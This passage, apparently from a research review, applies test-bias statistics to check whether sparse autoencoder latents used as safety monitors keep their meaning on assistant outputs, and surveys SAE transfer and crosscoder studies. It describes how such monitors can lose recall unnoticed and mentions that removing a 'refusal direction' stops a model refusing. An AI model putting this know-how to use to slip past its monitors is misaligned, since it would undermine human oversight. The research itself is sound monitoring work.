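Latent B has $D \approx -3.4$, with a standard error of about 0.46 if the passages are independent, so it is in class C. The negative sign means it fires less readily on the focal group. According to NCES's *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, part of the technical manual for the main US survey of school achievement, values for test items usually lie between about −3 and +3, so latent B would be an extreme item.

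These classes are conventions for exams, and they allow quite large changes in a monitor. If recall starts at 80%, a $D$ of −1 means it falls to 72%, and a $D$ of −1.5 means it falls to 68%. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, also found that the rule for class C often detects few of the affected items, even in large samples. Someone who uses a latent to catch dangerous requests should therefore choose a tolerable loss of recall in advance instead of relying on these classes.

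A difference in percentage points is easier to picture. If latent B had responded to policy outputs as it does to base text, it would have fired on 332 of them. It fired on 98, a shortfall of 23 percentage points. For items with more than two possible scores, Maeda and Lu use the standardized mean difference, which compares the focal group's average with the average it would have had if it had scored like the reference group at each level. The same calculation works on a latent's actual values, which matters when an alarm threshold is above zero.

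### When the difference depends on the concept

Latent B's odds ratio is 16 in passages with the concept and 0.66 in passages without it, so a single odds ratio would not fully describe what happened to it. On policy outputs, the latent fires less readily when the concept is present and slightly more readily when it is absent. This is non-uniform DIF, a group difference that varies with the level of the thing measured. In uniform DIF, the odds ratio is the same at every level.

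Opposite changes can cancel in the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio. For example, a third latent might have the same results on base text but fire on 200 of the 400 policy outputs with the concept and 52 of the 600 without it. Its recall would have fallen from 80% to 50% and its false-alarm rate would have risen from 2% to almost 9%, yet the odds ratio would be exactly 1. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) points out that the procedure is not designed to detect non-uniform effects.

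Logistic regression can detect them. Swaminathan and Rogers introduced this use of it in 1990, and Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, sets it out as three models of $\eta$, which here is the log-odds that the latent fires:

$$
\begin{aligned}
M_0:\ \eta &= \beta_0 + \beta_1 T \\
M_1:\ \eta &= \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 G \\
M_2:\ \eta &= \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 TG
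\end{aligned}
$$

$T$ is the matching variable, here 1 if the concept is present and 0 if absent, and $G$ is 0 for base text and 1 for policy outputs. If $M_1$ fits better than $M_0$, that is evidence of uniform DIF. If $M_2$ fits better than $M_1$, the DIF is non-uniform.

For latent B, $M_2$ gives $\beta_1 = 5.28$ and $\beta_3 = -3.19$. The presence of the concept raises the log-odds of firing by 5.28 in base text but by only 2.09 in policy outputs, so firing is a much weaker sign of the concept in policy outputs. The standard error of $\beta_3$ is 0.44, which leaves little doubt that the effect is non-uniform. False alarms rise from 18 in 900 passages in base text to 18 in 600 in policy outputs, but this could be chance, since $\beta_2$ is 0.42 with a standard error of 0.34.

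Paek compared ways of testing these models on simulated exams with 100 to 500 examinees per group. The likelihood-ratio and score tests consistently did better than the Wald test, which Swaminathan and Rogers had used. Testing for one kind of DIF at a time also worked better than testing for both at once. *Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF* compared logistic regression with a rival method, SIB, in 384 simulated conditions and found that logistic regression was as powerful as SIB at detecting such items.

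With a yes-or-no rating, comparing the two strata by eye shows much the same thing as the regression. The regression is more useful when raters grade the concept, say from 0 to 4, because it can show that a latent still fires on strong cases but no longer fires on weak ones. It assumes the log-odds of firing are linear in the grade, so the firing rate at each grade is worth plotting first.

### Why an invariant latent can still mislead

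Latent A passes every one of these tests, but its precision still depends on the text. If $r$ is recall, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $p$ the share of passages that contain the concept, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.02$, precision is 96% when 40% of passages contain the concept and 82% when 10% do. If only 10 passages in 1,000 contain it, the latent fires on 8 of those and on about 20 of the other 990, so precision is about 29%. If only one passage in 1,000 does, precision is 4%. The label describes the latent as accurately as before, but at these two lowest rates most of the passages the latent flags do not contain the concept.

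This matters because people usually want monitors for rare things. If 10 passages in 1,000 contain the concept, latent A would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% to reach 90% precision, less than a twentieth of its measured 2%. A sample of 900 passages is too small to establish a rate that low. Even the 2% is uncertain, because 18 false alarms in 900 passages are compatible with a true rate between about 1.3% and 3.1%. Precision on the rare concept could therefore be anywhere from about 20% to 39%.

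The formula also explains why latent B's precision stayed at 82%. Its recall fell to a quarter of what it had been, but the concept became four times as common, so the number of correct firings stayed at 80. On text where the concept appears in 10 passages per 1,000, latent B's precision would be about 6%. Precision measured on one source is therefore a poor guide to precision on another. It is better to report recall and the false-alarm rate separately and calculate precision for the text where the latent will be used.

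### Errors in the ratings

The procedure assumes that passages with the same rating contain the concept to the same degree. In *Type I Error Inflation for Detecting DIF in the Presence of Impact*, DeMars (2010) explains how a similar assumption can fail for test scores. If two groups differ in ability, people matched on an imperfect score still differ in ability on average, so a fair item can look biased.

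Latent A shows how large this effect can be. If the raters miss one in ten passages that contain the concept and wrongly mark one in twenty of the others, equally in both sources, then 6.6% of the policy outputs rated "absent" really contain the concept, compared with 1.2% of the base passages. The policy figure is higher because the concept is more common in policy outputs. Latent A fires on many of these mislabeled passages, so it appears to fire more readily on policy outputs. The expected odds ratio is 0.40, which makes $D$ about +2.1, so ordinary rating errors put latent A in class C even though it has not changed.

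Raters may also make different errors on the two sources. Assistants often begin a refusal with "I'm sorry, but". Suppose the researcher's definition of an apology excludes these openings, but the raters count 100 of them in the policy outputs as apologies. If latent A ignores them at its usual rate, its apparent recall on policy outputs drops from 80% to 64%, and $D$ is about −1.3, in class B. A language model used as a rater may make different errors on text written by a similar model than on web text.

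A researcher can reduce the problem by removing formatting that reveals the source, mixing the passages before rating, and having people carefully re-rate a random sample from each source. The re-rated sample also shows what share of each stratum really contains the concept, which lets the researcher solve for the latent's true recall and false-alarm rate. In the example with equal errors, this correction recovers the 80% recall and 2% false-alarm rate in both sources. It fails if the raters' errors tend to coincide with the latent's, for example if both miss sarcasm.

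An item can show a real difference without being flawed. According to NCES's *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria*, a committee of test developers and subject specialists reviews the flagged items and decides whether the difference is unfair. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of about 42,000 school test items. Many of the words linked to DIF belonged to minor topics the test was meant to cover.

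Latent B could have a similar explanation. Suppose it fires on 95% of personal apologies and 20% of formulaic ones. If 80% of the apologies in base text are personal and all those in policy outputs are formulaic, recall will be 80% in base text and 20% in policy outputs, even though the latent fires on each kind of apology at the same rate in both. The label "apology" would then be too broad. Reading the 320 missed passages and rating the two kinds separately would reveal this.

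### Matching on other latents

Rating thousands of passages takes a lot of work, but the SAE already provides thousands of measurements of each one. Psychometricians match examinees on their total test score, and one could similarly match passages on how many related latents fire.

But the related latents may have changed too. Suppose twenty latents respond to apology and regret, and all of them fire less readily on policy outputs. If five of them fire on a policy output and five on a base passage, the policy output will contain more apology. The latent being tested will then look invariant if it has weakened as much as the twenty, and will look as if it now fires too readily if it has kept its meaning.

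Test developers have this problem because they can't observe ability directly. If every item is harder for one group, either the group is less able or the items are all biased against it, and developers can't tell which from the answers alone. The usual solution is to use anchors, items that developers assume work the same way in both groups. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) explains that fixing the anchors' differential item functioning (DIF) at zero lets the model separate a difference in ability from a difference in the items.

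Developers who don't know which items are free of DIF can start with all of them, remove the ones that show DIF, and recalculate the matching score. This is called purification, or refinement. Zwick found that it improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction but can reduce it when the DIF is balanced, and recommends it when nothing is known about the pattern. Other methods search for the solution in which the fewest items have DIF. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) takes this approach and warns that when DIF is pervasive, the method may still flag only a few items, a result that should be interpreted with caution.

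That warning applies to latents, since moving from web pages to assistant replies could affect much of a dictionary at once. But a person can read a passage and judge whether it contains an apology, while an examinee's ability can't be observed directly. Independent ratings therefore remove the need for anchors when the feature is a property of the text. If it is a property of the model's processing, such as being about to refuse, the researcher can sample several continuations from the model and match on how often it refuses. Anchor latents make sense mainly when neither option works, and then only if the researcher has checked the anchors against ratings.

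### How many passages and how many latents

NCES uses guidelines of 700 students in the larger group and 300 in the smaller one, and Maeda and Lu say that DIF analysis requires at least hundreds of examinees per group. For a latent, the sample size is usually limited by the number of passages that contain the concept. A recall of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 such passages and almost 13 with 10. Because the comparison is made within strata, a researcher can collect extra passages with the concept without biasing the odds ratio. The researcher then needs a separate random sample to estimate how often the concept naturally occurs.

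Passages from one conversation, or several replies to one prompt, are clustered like tokens from one document. If each source supplies ten passages from each of 100 conversations, and firing has a correlation of 0.2 between passages in the same conversation, the 1,000 passages give about as much information as 360 independent ones. The standard error of latent B's $D$ would rise from 0.46 to about 0.77. Latent B would stay in class C, but a borderline latent might not. Taking one passage per conversation avoids the problem.

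Testing a whole dictionary also produces false positives. Among 32,768 latents with no DIF, tests at the 5% level would flag about 1,600. Test developers face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, from the testing company ACT, points out that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be false, and that stricter thresholds would also miss more real cases. Kim's *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning* compares three adjustments for testing many items.

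A common adjustment is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged items to a chosen level $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, and flags the first $k$ items. With $q = 0.05$ and 32,768 latents, if only one latent is flagged, its p-value must be at most about 1.5 in a million.

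In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) also controlled the false discovery rate, using a method called knockoffs. The method creates an artificial copy of each latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the outcome. It then keeps only the latents that predict the outcome clearly better than their copies. Enkhbayar used an SAE with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and tested the 512 most active latents on 4,096 movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512.

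A latent for dates has no reason to predict whether a review is positive, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations does not follow. The guarantee also assumes that the latents are normally distributed, which is a poor fit for values that are mostly zero. The study tested whether latents relate to sentiment in one dataset, not whether that relation stays the same in another. The statistical idea could be adapted to DIF, but restricting the test to the most active latents would leave out many of the rare ones that people want for monitoring.

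The number of ratings needed limits how many latents can be tested more than the statistics do. Each latent has its own concept, so testing all 32,768 on 2,000 passages each would take about 65 million judgments. Testing the twenty or so latents that someone relies on is more realistic. Even if all twenty had kept their meaning, tests at the 5% level would flag about one by chance, and retesting it on a fresh sample of passages would usually clear it.

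### Item analysis on language-model benchmarks

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language-model benchmarks, treating the models as examinees. Most of this work uses item response theory, which predicts whether a respondent will answer an item correctly from the respondent's ability and the item's difficulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses it to save computation by choosing the most informative questions for each model, which are those whose difficulty is close to the model's current ability. Standard item response models assume that a more able language model is more likely to succeed on every question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by placing language models and questions in a shared space and letting the distance between them affect the predicted answer, so a question can favor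 one language model over another of equal ability.

The closest parallel to testing a latent on new text is a DIF study of translated questions. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 models of under 20 billion parameters on two benchmarks, MGSM (grade-school mathematics problems) and Global MMLU (questions on many academic subjects). They used as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They then tested whether each remaining question was harder or easier than its English version, after allowing for the overall difficulty of the language, and controlled false discoveries with Benjamini-Hochberg.

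On average, 48.3% of the MGSM questions and 31.8% of the MMLU questions tested showed significant DIF relative to English. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, 63%. The average shifts in difficulty were 1.14 and 1.50 logits, or about 2.7 and 3.5 on the ETS scale. Estimation error probably inflates these averages, because they ignore the direction of each shift and only about 100 models served as examinees. The anchors are also questionable, because the study used the same answers to choose them and to test the other items, and a stable ranking does not prove that a question is free of DIF.

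Still, the rates are high enough to show that a faithful translation often changes how a question works. The study tested only for differences in difficulty (uniform DIF), whereas latent B lost discrimination. Discrimination is how well a question separates strong models from weak ones, and it varied so much across languages that Dhar and colleagues could not find anchors for it.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) paired each model's answers to the same questionnaire items in Chinese and English and measured the change. The paper did not interpret the result as conventional DIF because the comparison was not matched on the underlying trait.

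No published study appears to have applied DIF or item response theory to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The nearest work measures recall. According to Tian and colleagues, researchers have done this by generating new text from a latent's label, searching existing datasets for passages that fit the label, or testing whether latents can detect concepts from a fixed list. These methods could supply the passages and some of the ratings for a DIF test, but nobody has estimated what share of latents would fail one.

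## Checking that a dictionary still fits the new text and the new model

Rating passages for each latent is slow, so it makes sense to check first whether the SAE can still reconstruct the model's activations. If it can't, the values of its latents are suspect, whatever the latents mean. This check needs no ratings and covers the whole dictionary at once. Researchers have mostly used it to test whether an SAE trained on a base model still works on the assistant built from it.

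### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose an SAE rebuilds a base model's activations well on web pages, but does badly with the assistant's activations on chats. Either the text or the model could be responsible. A crossed design separates them:

| Test | SAE trained on | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Base model, base text | Base | Base |
| New text | Base model, base text | Base | Chat |
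| New text and new model | Base model, base text | Chat | Chat |
| Ceiling | Chat model, chat text | Chat | Chat |

The new-text test differs from the home test only in the text, and switching to the chat model then changes only the model. The ceiling shows how well an SAE of the same kind can do on the assistant, and so how much a researcher could gain by training a new one.

Running the base SAE on the chat model with base text would complete the design. Without that test, a researcher can't tell whether changing the model worsens the SAE's fit equally on both kinds of text. The fit may worsen more on chats, since post-training mainly targets how the model handles conversations.

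### Three measures of fit

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's errors with the natural spread of the activations:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting $\mu$. Many papers instead report explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU.

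FVU can rise even if the errors don't. If the average squared error is 10 and the variance is 50, FVU is 0.20. On narrower text with a variance of 40, the same error gives 0.25. Comparing two SAEs on the same activations avoids this problem because both errors are divided by the same variance.

Papers also define variance explained differently. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error by the average of $\lVert x \rVert^2$ without subtracting $\mu$. If that average is 100 and $\lVert \mu \rVert^2$ is 60, an average squared error of 10 gives 90% of the variance explained by this formula but 75% by the usual one.

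The second measure, added loss, is how much the SAE's reconstruction errors worsen the model's next-token predictions. A researcher measures it by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and running the rest of the model. Added loss is harder to interpret on a user's messages, because developers usually don't train assistants to predict them.

Some papers convert added loss into a share of loss recovered, which *Aligned Training* (2026) defines as

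$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ the loss with the activation set to zero. Zeroing an activation does so much damage that almost any SAE looks good by comparison. Kissane and colleagues, in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a 2024 study of the small assistant Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, report that an SAE trained on web text recovered 95.1% of the loss on chats and one trained on chats recovered 96.2%. The added losses were 0.50 and 0.39. In other words, the reconstructions lowered the probability of the correct token by about 39% and 32% on (geometric) average, which sounds much less reassuring.

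The third measure is the average number of latents that fire on a token, often written $L_0$. An SAE can usually reduce its error by using more latents, so FVU should be compared at similar values of $L_0$. A sudden increase in $L_0$ is also a sign of poor fit, except with TopK, which fixes the number.

### Six base models and their assistants

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran the four tests on two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, from 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, 100 active per token, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. For the base SAEs, they used 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of pretraining text.

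Changing the text raised FVU by about 5%, and changing the model added another 2–3%. The base SAEs ended up about 9% worse than the SAEs trained on the chat models. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or percentages of the starting value. If FVU starts at 0.20, a 5% rise takes it to 0.25 if the figures are percentage points and to 0.21 if they are relative. Either way, changing the text raised FVU more than changing the model did.

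The ceiling is probably too low because the chat SAEs were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens. With equal training, the gap would likely be wider than 9%. Even with less training, the chat SAEs did slightly better on chats than the base SAEs did on base text, if the percentages can be added. So the base SAEs had trouble with chats because they were trained on different data, not because chats are harder to reconstruct in general.

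Qwen2.5 was an exception, with almost no loss of fit in any test. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the training data of Qwen's base models. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints could be used to test it.

The result may not extend to every Qwen model or every layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied an SAE for the Qwen3-1.7B base model to the last layer of the assistant version. The SAE explained only 50% of the variance on 549 questions that the assistant had refused or answered wrongly. The study gives no matching figure for the base model, so the SAE may have fitted that model poorly too. Wang and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Their base SAEs also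 transferred to an instruction-tuned version, except at the deepest layer. Galichin and colleagues did not test the last quarter of their models' layers, so the good transfer they found may not hold there.

The chat text also limits what we can conclude from these numbers, because it came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and many different assistants. The models were therefore tested on replies that other models had written. The 5% measures how much worse the dictionary fits when the text changes from pretraining text to conversations in general, not to policy outputs. A model can usually predict its own replies better than another model's, and it isn't obvious how that would affect FVU. This would be easy to measure by having each assistant answer the same user messages and running the third and fourth tests on the answers.

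### Earlier results on changing the model

Kissane and colleagues tried a small version of that experiment in 2024. They had the assistant version of Mistral-7B answer about 50 instructions and tested two SAEs on its replies, one trained on the base model and one on the assistant. Both SAEs were trained on web text and reconstructed it better than the replies. But the base SAE added about as little loss as the assistant SAE.

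The main experiment used the same web text and changed only the model. SAEs for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked almost equally well on the base and chat versions. SAEs for the first Gemma 2B did not transfer, apparently because fine-tuning had changed that model's weights an unusual amount.

The good results exclude fewer than 1% of activations, which had far larger norms than the rest. These occurred mostly at the first token of a text and at some line breaks, and the SAEs reconstructed them so badly that including them would have distorted the averages. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring typical fit, but a monitor has to process every token, so anyone running one should check how the latents behave on the excluded tokens.

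A student project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, shows what a clear failure looks like. It tested existing base SAEs on a version of Mistral-7B trained further on mathematics and a version of the first Gemma 2B trained further on Python code. It also excluded unusually long activations from the loss and variance figures:

| | Active latents | Added loss | Variance explained |
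|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 83 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 90 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2B, base | 54 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2B, Python | 85 | 4.21 | −10.27 |

A value of −10.27 means the squared error was about eleven times the variance, so guessing the average activation would have been far more accurate. In the test sample, 48% of the latents never fired on the base model, but almost all of them fired on the Python version.

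The table also shows that no single measure is enough. Mistral's explained variance fell by 10 points while its added loss hardly changed, so most of the new error was probably in directions that the later layers don't use much. Explained variance is also a poor way to compare SAEs for different models, because the SAE for the Gemma base model explained far more variance than the one for Mistral but added more than three times as much loss.

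Activations on the same tokens before and after fine-tuning had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma, which matches these results. Measuring this similarity doesn't require an SAE, so it is a useful first check, though two models are too few to set a threshold. The Gemma model had also gone through two rounds of further training, first as an assistant and then on code.

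### The text an SAE learned from

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the text. They trained one SAE on the Pile, a large collection of web pages and other documents, and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both used activations from Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens. The researchers then tested each SAE on both kinds of text:

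| Trained on | Tested on | Active latents | Added loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.28 | 80.8% |
| Pile | Chats | 75 | 0.50 | 75.4% |
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 0.39 | 81.2% |
| Chats | Pile | 71 | 0.62 | 74.2% |

Moving the Pile SAE to chats reduced explained variance by 5.4 percentage points, even though the SAE used more latents there. That is close to the figure from Galichin and colleagues, if theirs is also in percentage points. The test used only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens, so small differences in the table mean little.

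The seemingly small drop from 81% to 75% concealed a large difference on refusal, a concept that matters for safety. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" in chat models, which is the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Removing this direction makes a model stop refusing, so a good SAE for a chat model should represent it.

The chat SAE represented the direction much better than the Pile SAE, which needed more than 32 latents to approximate it better than a single chat latent did. That chat latent fired mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest Pile latent seemed to represent mentions of harm in general, and often fired on words such as "bomb". When the researchers removed each latent's direction from the model and gave it 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat latent's direction prevented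 more refusals.

They suggest that the Pile SAE lacked a clean refusal latent because harmful instructions are rare in the Pile. An SAE with a limited number of latents gains little by using one for a rare concept. Text about harm is more common, so a latent for it is more useful. If this is right, a much wider SAE or a different mixture of text should help, but they tested neither. They also used one small model and trained one SAE per condition.

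The 2024 results suggesting that SAEs carry over came from changing the model, and those suggesting that SAEs depend heavily on their data came from changing the text, so the two sets conflict less than they seem to. Kissane and colleagues compared the two changes directly and found that an SAE trained on the base model with chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. The crossed design in *Feature Drift* is consistent with this. The two sets of results also use different measures, and average reconstruction can look much the same while one rare concept is badly represented. The first Gemma 2B is a separate case, in which the model itself had changed too much.

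This suggests that an SAE trained on the base model with chat text may be better for monitoring an assistant than one trained on the assistant with web text.

### Models of other sizes and pruned models

An SAE can't be applied directly to a model whose activations have a different number of entries. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) therefore learn two affine maps between the models, each a matrix plus an offset. One map, $P_\uparrow x + b_\uparrow$, estimates the larger model's activations from the smaller model's, and the other, $P_\downarrow x + b_\downarrow$, does the reverse. Training penalizes each map's error, and also the error left after applying one map and then the other.

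To use a small model's SAE on a large one, the researchers map the activation down, apply the SAE, and map the result back up. These steps combine into a new SAE with

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}P_\downarrow, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = P_\uparrow W_{\text{dec}},$$

and adjusted offsets. The latents keep their index numbers, and in principle their labels. The fit is much worse, however:

| Models | FVU, original | FVU, transferred | Added loss, original | Added loss, transferred |
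|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Part of the loss is unavoidable because an activation in GPT-2 medium has 1,024 entries, while the transferred directions can span at most the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. The transferred SAE can still be a low-compute starting point for training a new one.

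The average also hides differences between kinds of latent. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, so a sentence about buying fruit might become one about fostering pets. They called a latent structural if it fired on every version, as one for the last comma in a list would, and semantic otherwise. They then measured the correlation between each latent's estimated effects on the next token in the small and large models. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, but semantic latents, which are usually the ones people want for monitoring, tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

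Concepts rarer in the text also transferred less well. The researchers took directions that make Gemma 2 2B reply in a given language and mapped them to Gemma 2 9B. The German direction produced German in 83% of replies, against 85% for the larger model's own direction. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. Languages more common in web text generally transferred better, but the comparison is noisy. The transferred French direction, for example, worked far better than the larger model's own (69% against 9%). Directions for following formatting instructions also transferred weakly between the assistant versions, possibly because the maps were trained only on web text, without the special markers that separate turns in a chat.

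Compression changes a model less. Pruning, one form of compression, sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights in the main layers of Gemma 2 2B and compared the original SAE with one trained on the pruned model. At the main site they tested, the original explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%. But the original added less loss (0.11 against 0.17), so it's not clear that retraining improved the SAE. The table has no result for the unpruned model, so it doesn't show how much fit the original SAE lost.

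*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that rare features survived pruning better than common ones in three model families. When the researchers trained new SAEs after pruning, the old latents that fired least often were much more likely to have a counterpart than those that fired most often. They suggest this is because common features share many weights, so removing weights is more likely to disturb them. Rare features are therefore not always the most fragile, but when one does fail, average measures are unlikely to reveal it.

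### What a good fit can hide

An average can completely hide such a failure. Suppose a latent should fire on one token in 100,000 and accounts for a fifth of the variance on those tokens. If it stops firing, FVU rises by 0.000002, which no one would notice next to an FVU of 0.20, but a monitor that depended on the latent would no longer work.

The average also hides differences between tokens. A rise in FVU from 0.20 to 0.25 could mean that the SAE fits slightly worse everywhere, or that it fits as well as before on about 94% of tokens and no better than guessing the average activation on the other 6%. Those 6% might be all the turn markers, or all the messages in one language. Calculating FVU separately for user messages, replies, turn markers and each language takes little extra work.

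Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the labels are still correct, because the formula for FVU doesn't include them. If post-training had repurposed the "apology" direction for refusals, the SAE would still reconstruct the activations correctly. In fact, Galichin and colleagues argue that base SAEs transfer well because fine-tuning does more to change when existing latents fire than to create new directions.

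How well an SAE fits does not determine which features it learns either. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, and in one case found that only 30% of the features were shared. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs that preserve a model's behavior need not learn reproducible features. A good fit can even come from the wrong layer. In the Qwen3 study, an early check appeared to show that the SAE explained 82% of the assistant's variance, but the researchers had used activations from four layers too early. On the right layer, the SAE explained 50%.

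Latents can also generalize poorly when the SAE is used on the model it was trained for. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered, and found that they transferred inconsistently from one set of questions to another. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Gemma 2 latents as inputs to classifiers of toxic text in five languages. Classifiers trained on English did worse in the other languages than classifiers trained on those languages.

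Individual latents can still work when the dictionary as a whole fits poorly. In the Python version of Gemma 2B, about 10% of the latents sampled still had activations that correlated above 0.8 with those in the base model, although this could be noise. In the Qwen3 study, intervening on the selected latents changed the model's behavior in all 30 cases tested, even though the dictionary explained only 50% of the variance. Poor reconstruction is a good reason to distrust a dictionary in general, but a latent that someone depends on is worth testing individually before they discard it.

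The rated passages from a DIF test allow a more specific check of fit. Following the approach that Kissane and colleagues used for refusal, let $r$ be the average activation on passages with the concept minus the average on passages without it, and let $\hat{r}$ be the same difference calculated from the SAE's reconstructions. The relative error is

$$\frac{\lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

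If this is small on base text and large on policy outputs, the dictionary has lost much of the concept, regardless of its average FVU. If it is small on both, the reconstruction still contains the concept, but the concept may be spread over dozens of latents instead of the one labeled for it.

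## Comparing features before and after post-training

An SAE can fit an assistant's activations well even if post-training has made some of its labels false. To find those labels, researchers compare individual latents before and after post-training. They either apply one unchanged SAE to both models or train a new dictionary on both at once. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same change.

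### A frozen SAE or a crosscoder

In the frozen-SAE procedure, a researcher applies the base model's SAE to the base and post-trained models' activations on the same passages and looks for the latents whose average values changed most. Because the encoder and decoder stay the same, latents can be matched across the models by index. But the dictionary may have no latent for a direction that only the post-trained model uses, in which case the SAE will approximate that direction with old latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

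The alternative is a crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced at Anthropic. For each token, a crosscoder reads both models' activations and computes a single value $f_j$ for each latent. It then rebuilds each model's activation with a separate decoder. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m}\lVert x^m-\hat{x}^m\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right),$$

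where $m$ runs over the two models and $d_j^m$ is latent $j$'s decoder vector for model $m$. These vectors can have any length. If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, training can lower the penalty by shrinking its base vector to zero. Researchers therefore sort latents by relative decoder norm:

$$R_j=\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert}$$

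A value near 0 means the latent is base-only, a value near 0.5 means the models share it, and a value near 1 means it is chat-only. Researchers have often taken a chat-only latent as a sign that post-training introduced the concept.

A crosscoder can follow a feature whose direction has changed. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a small Claude base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful. The two decoder vectors of a shared latent usually had a cosine similarity near 1, but some similarities were low or negative. A frozen SAE could miss a feature whose direction had changed this much, because its encoder was fitted to the old direction.

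But a crosscoder can't show that a latent has begun to fire on different passages, because both models share the value $f_j$. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the assistant also uses the base model's apology direction $u$ when it is about to refuse a request. A frozen SAE would show an old latent firing on new passages. A crosscoder would need two latents. One would fire on apologies, with $u$ in both decoders. The other would fire before refusals, with $u$ in the chat decoder and zero in the base decoder. The second latent's relative norm would be 1, so it would look like a new feature.

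Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found this effect in simulated data, where the crosscoder learned exclusive latents for features that both models had but that often activated on different inputs. In the example, the two latents would have identical chat vectors, so a researcher could detect the problem by comparing each chat-only latent's direction with those of the shared latents.

### Shared latents that look new

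A latent can also look chat-only even when the base model represents the same concept on the same passages. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two effects of the crosscoder's training loss.

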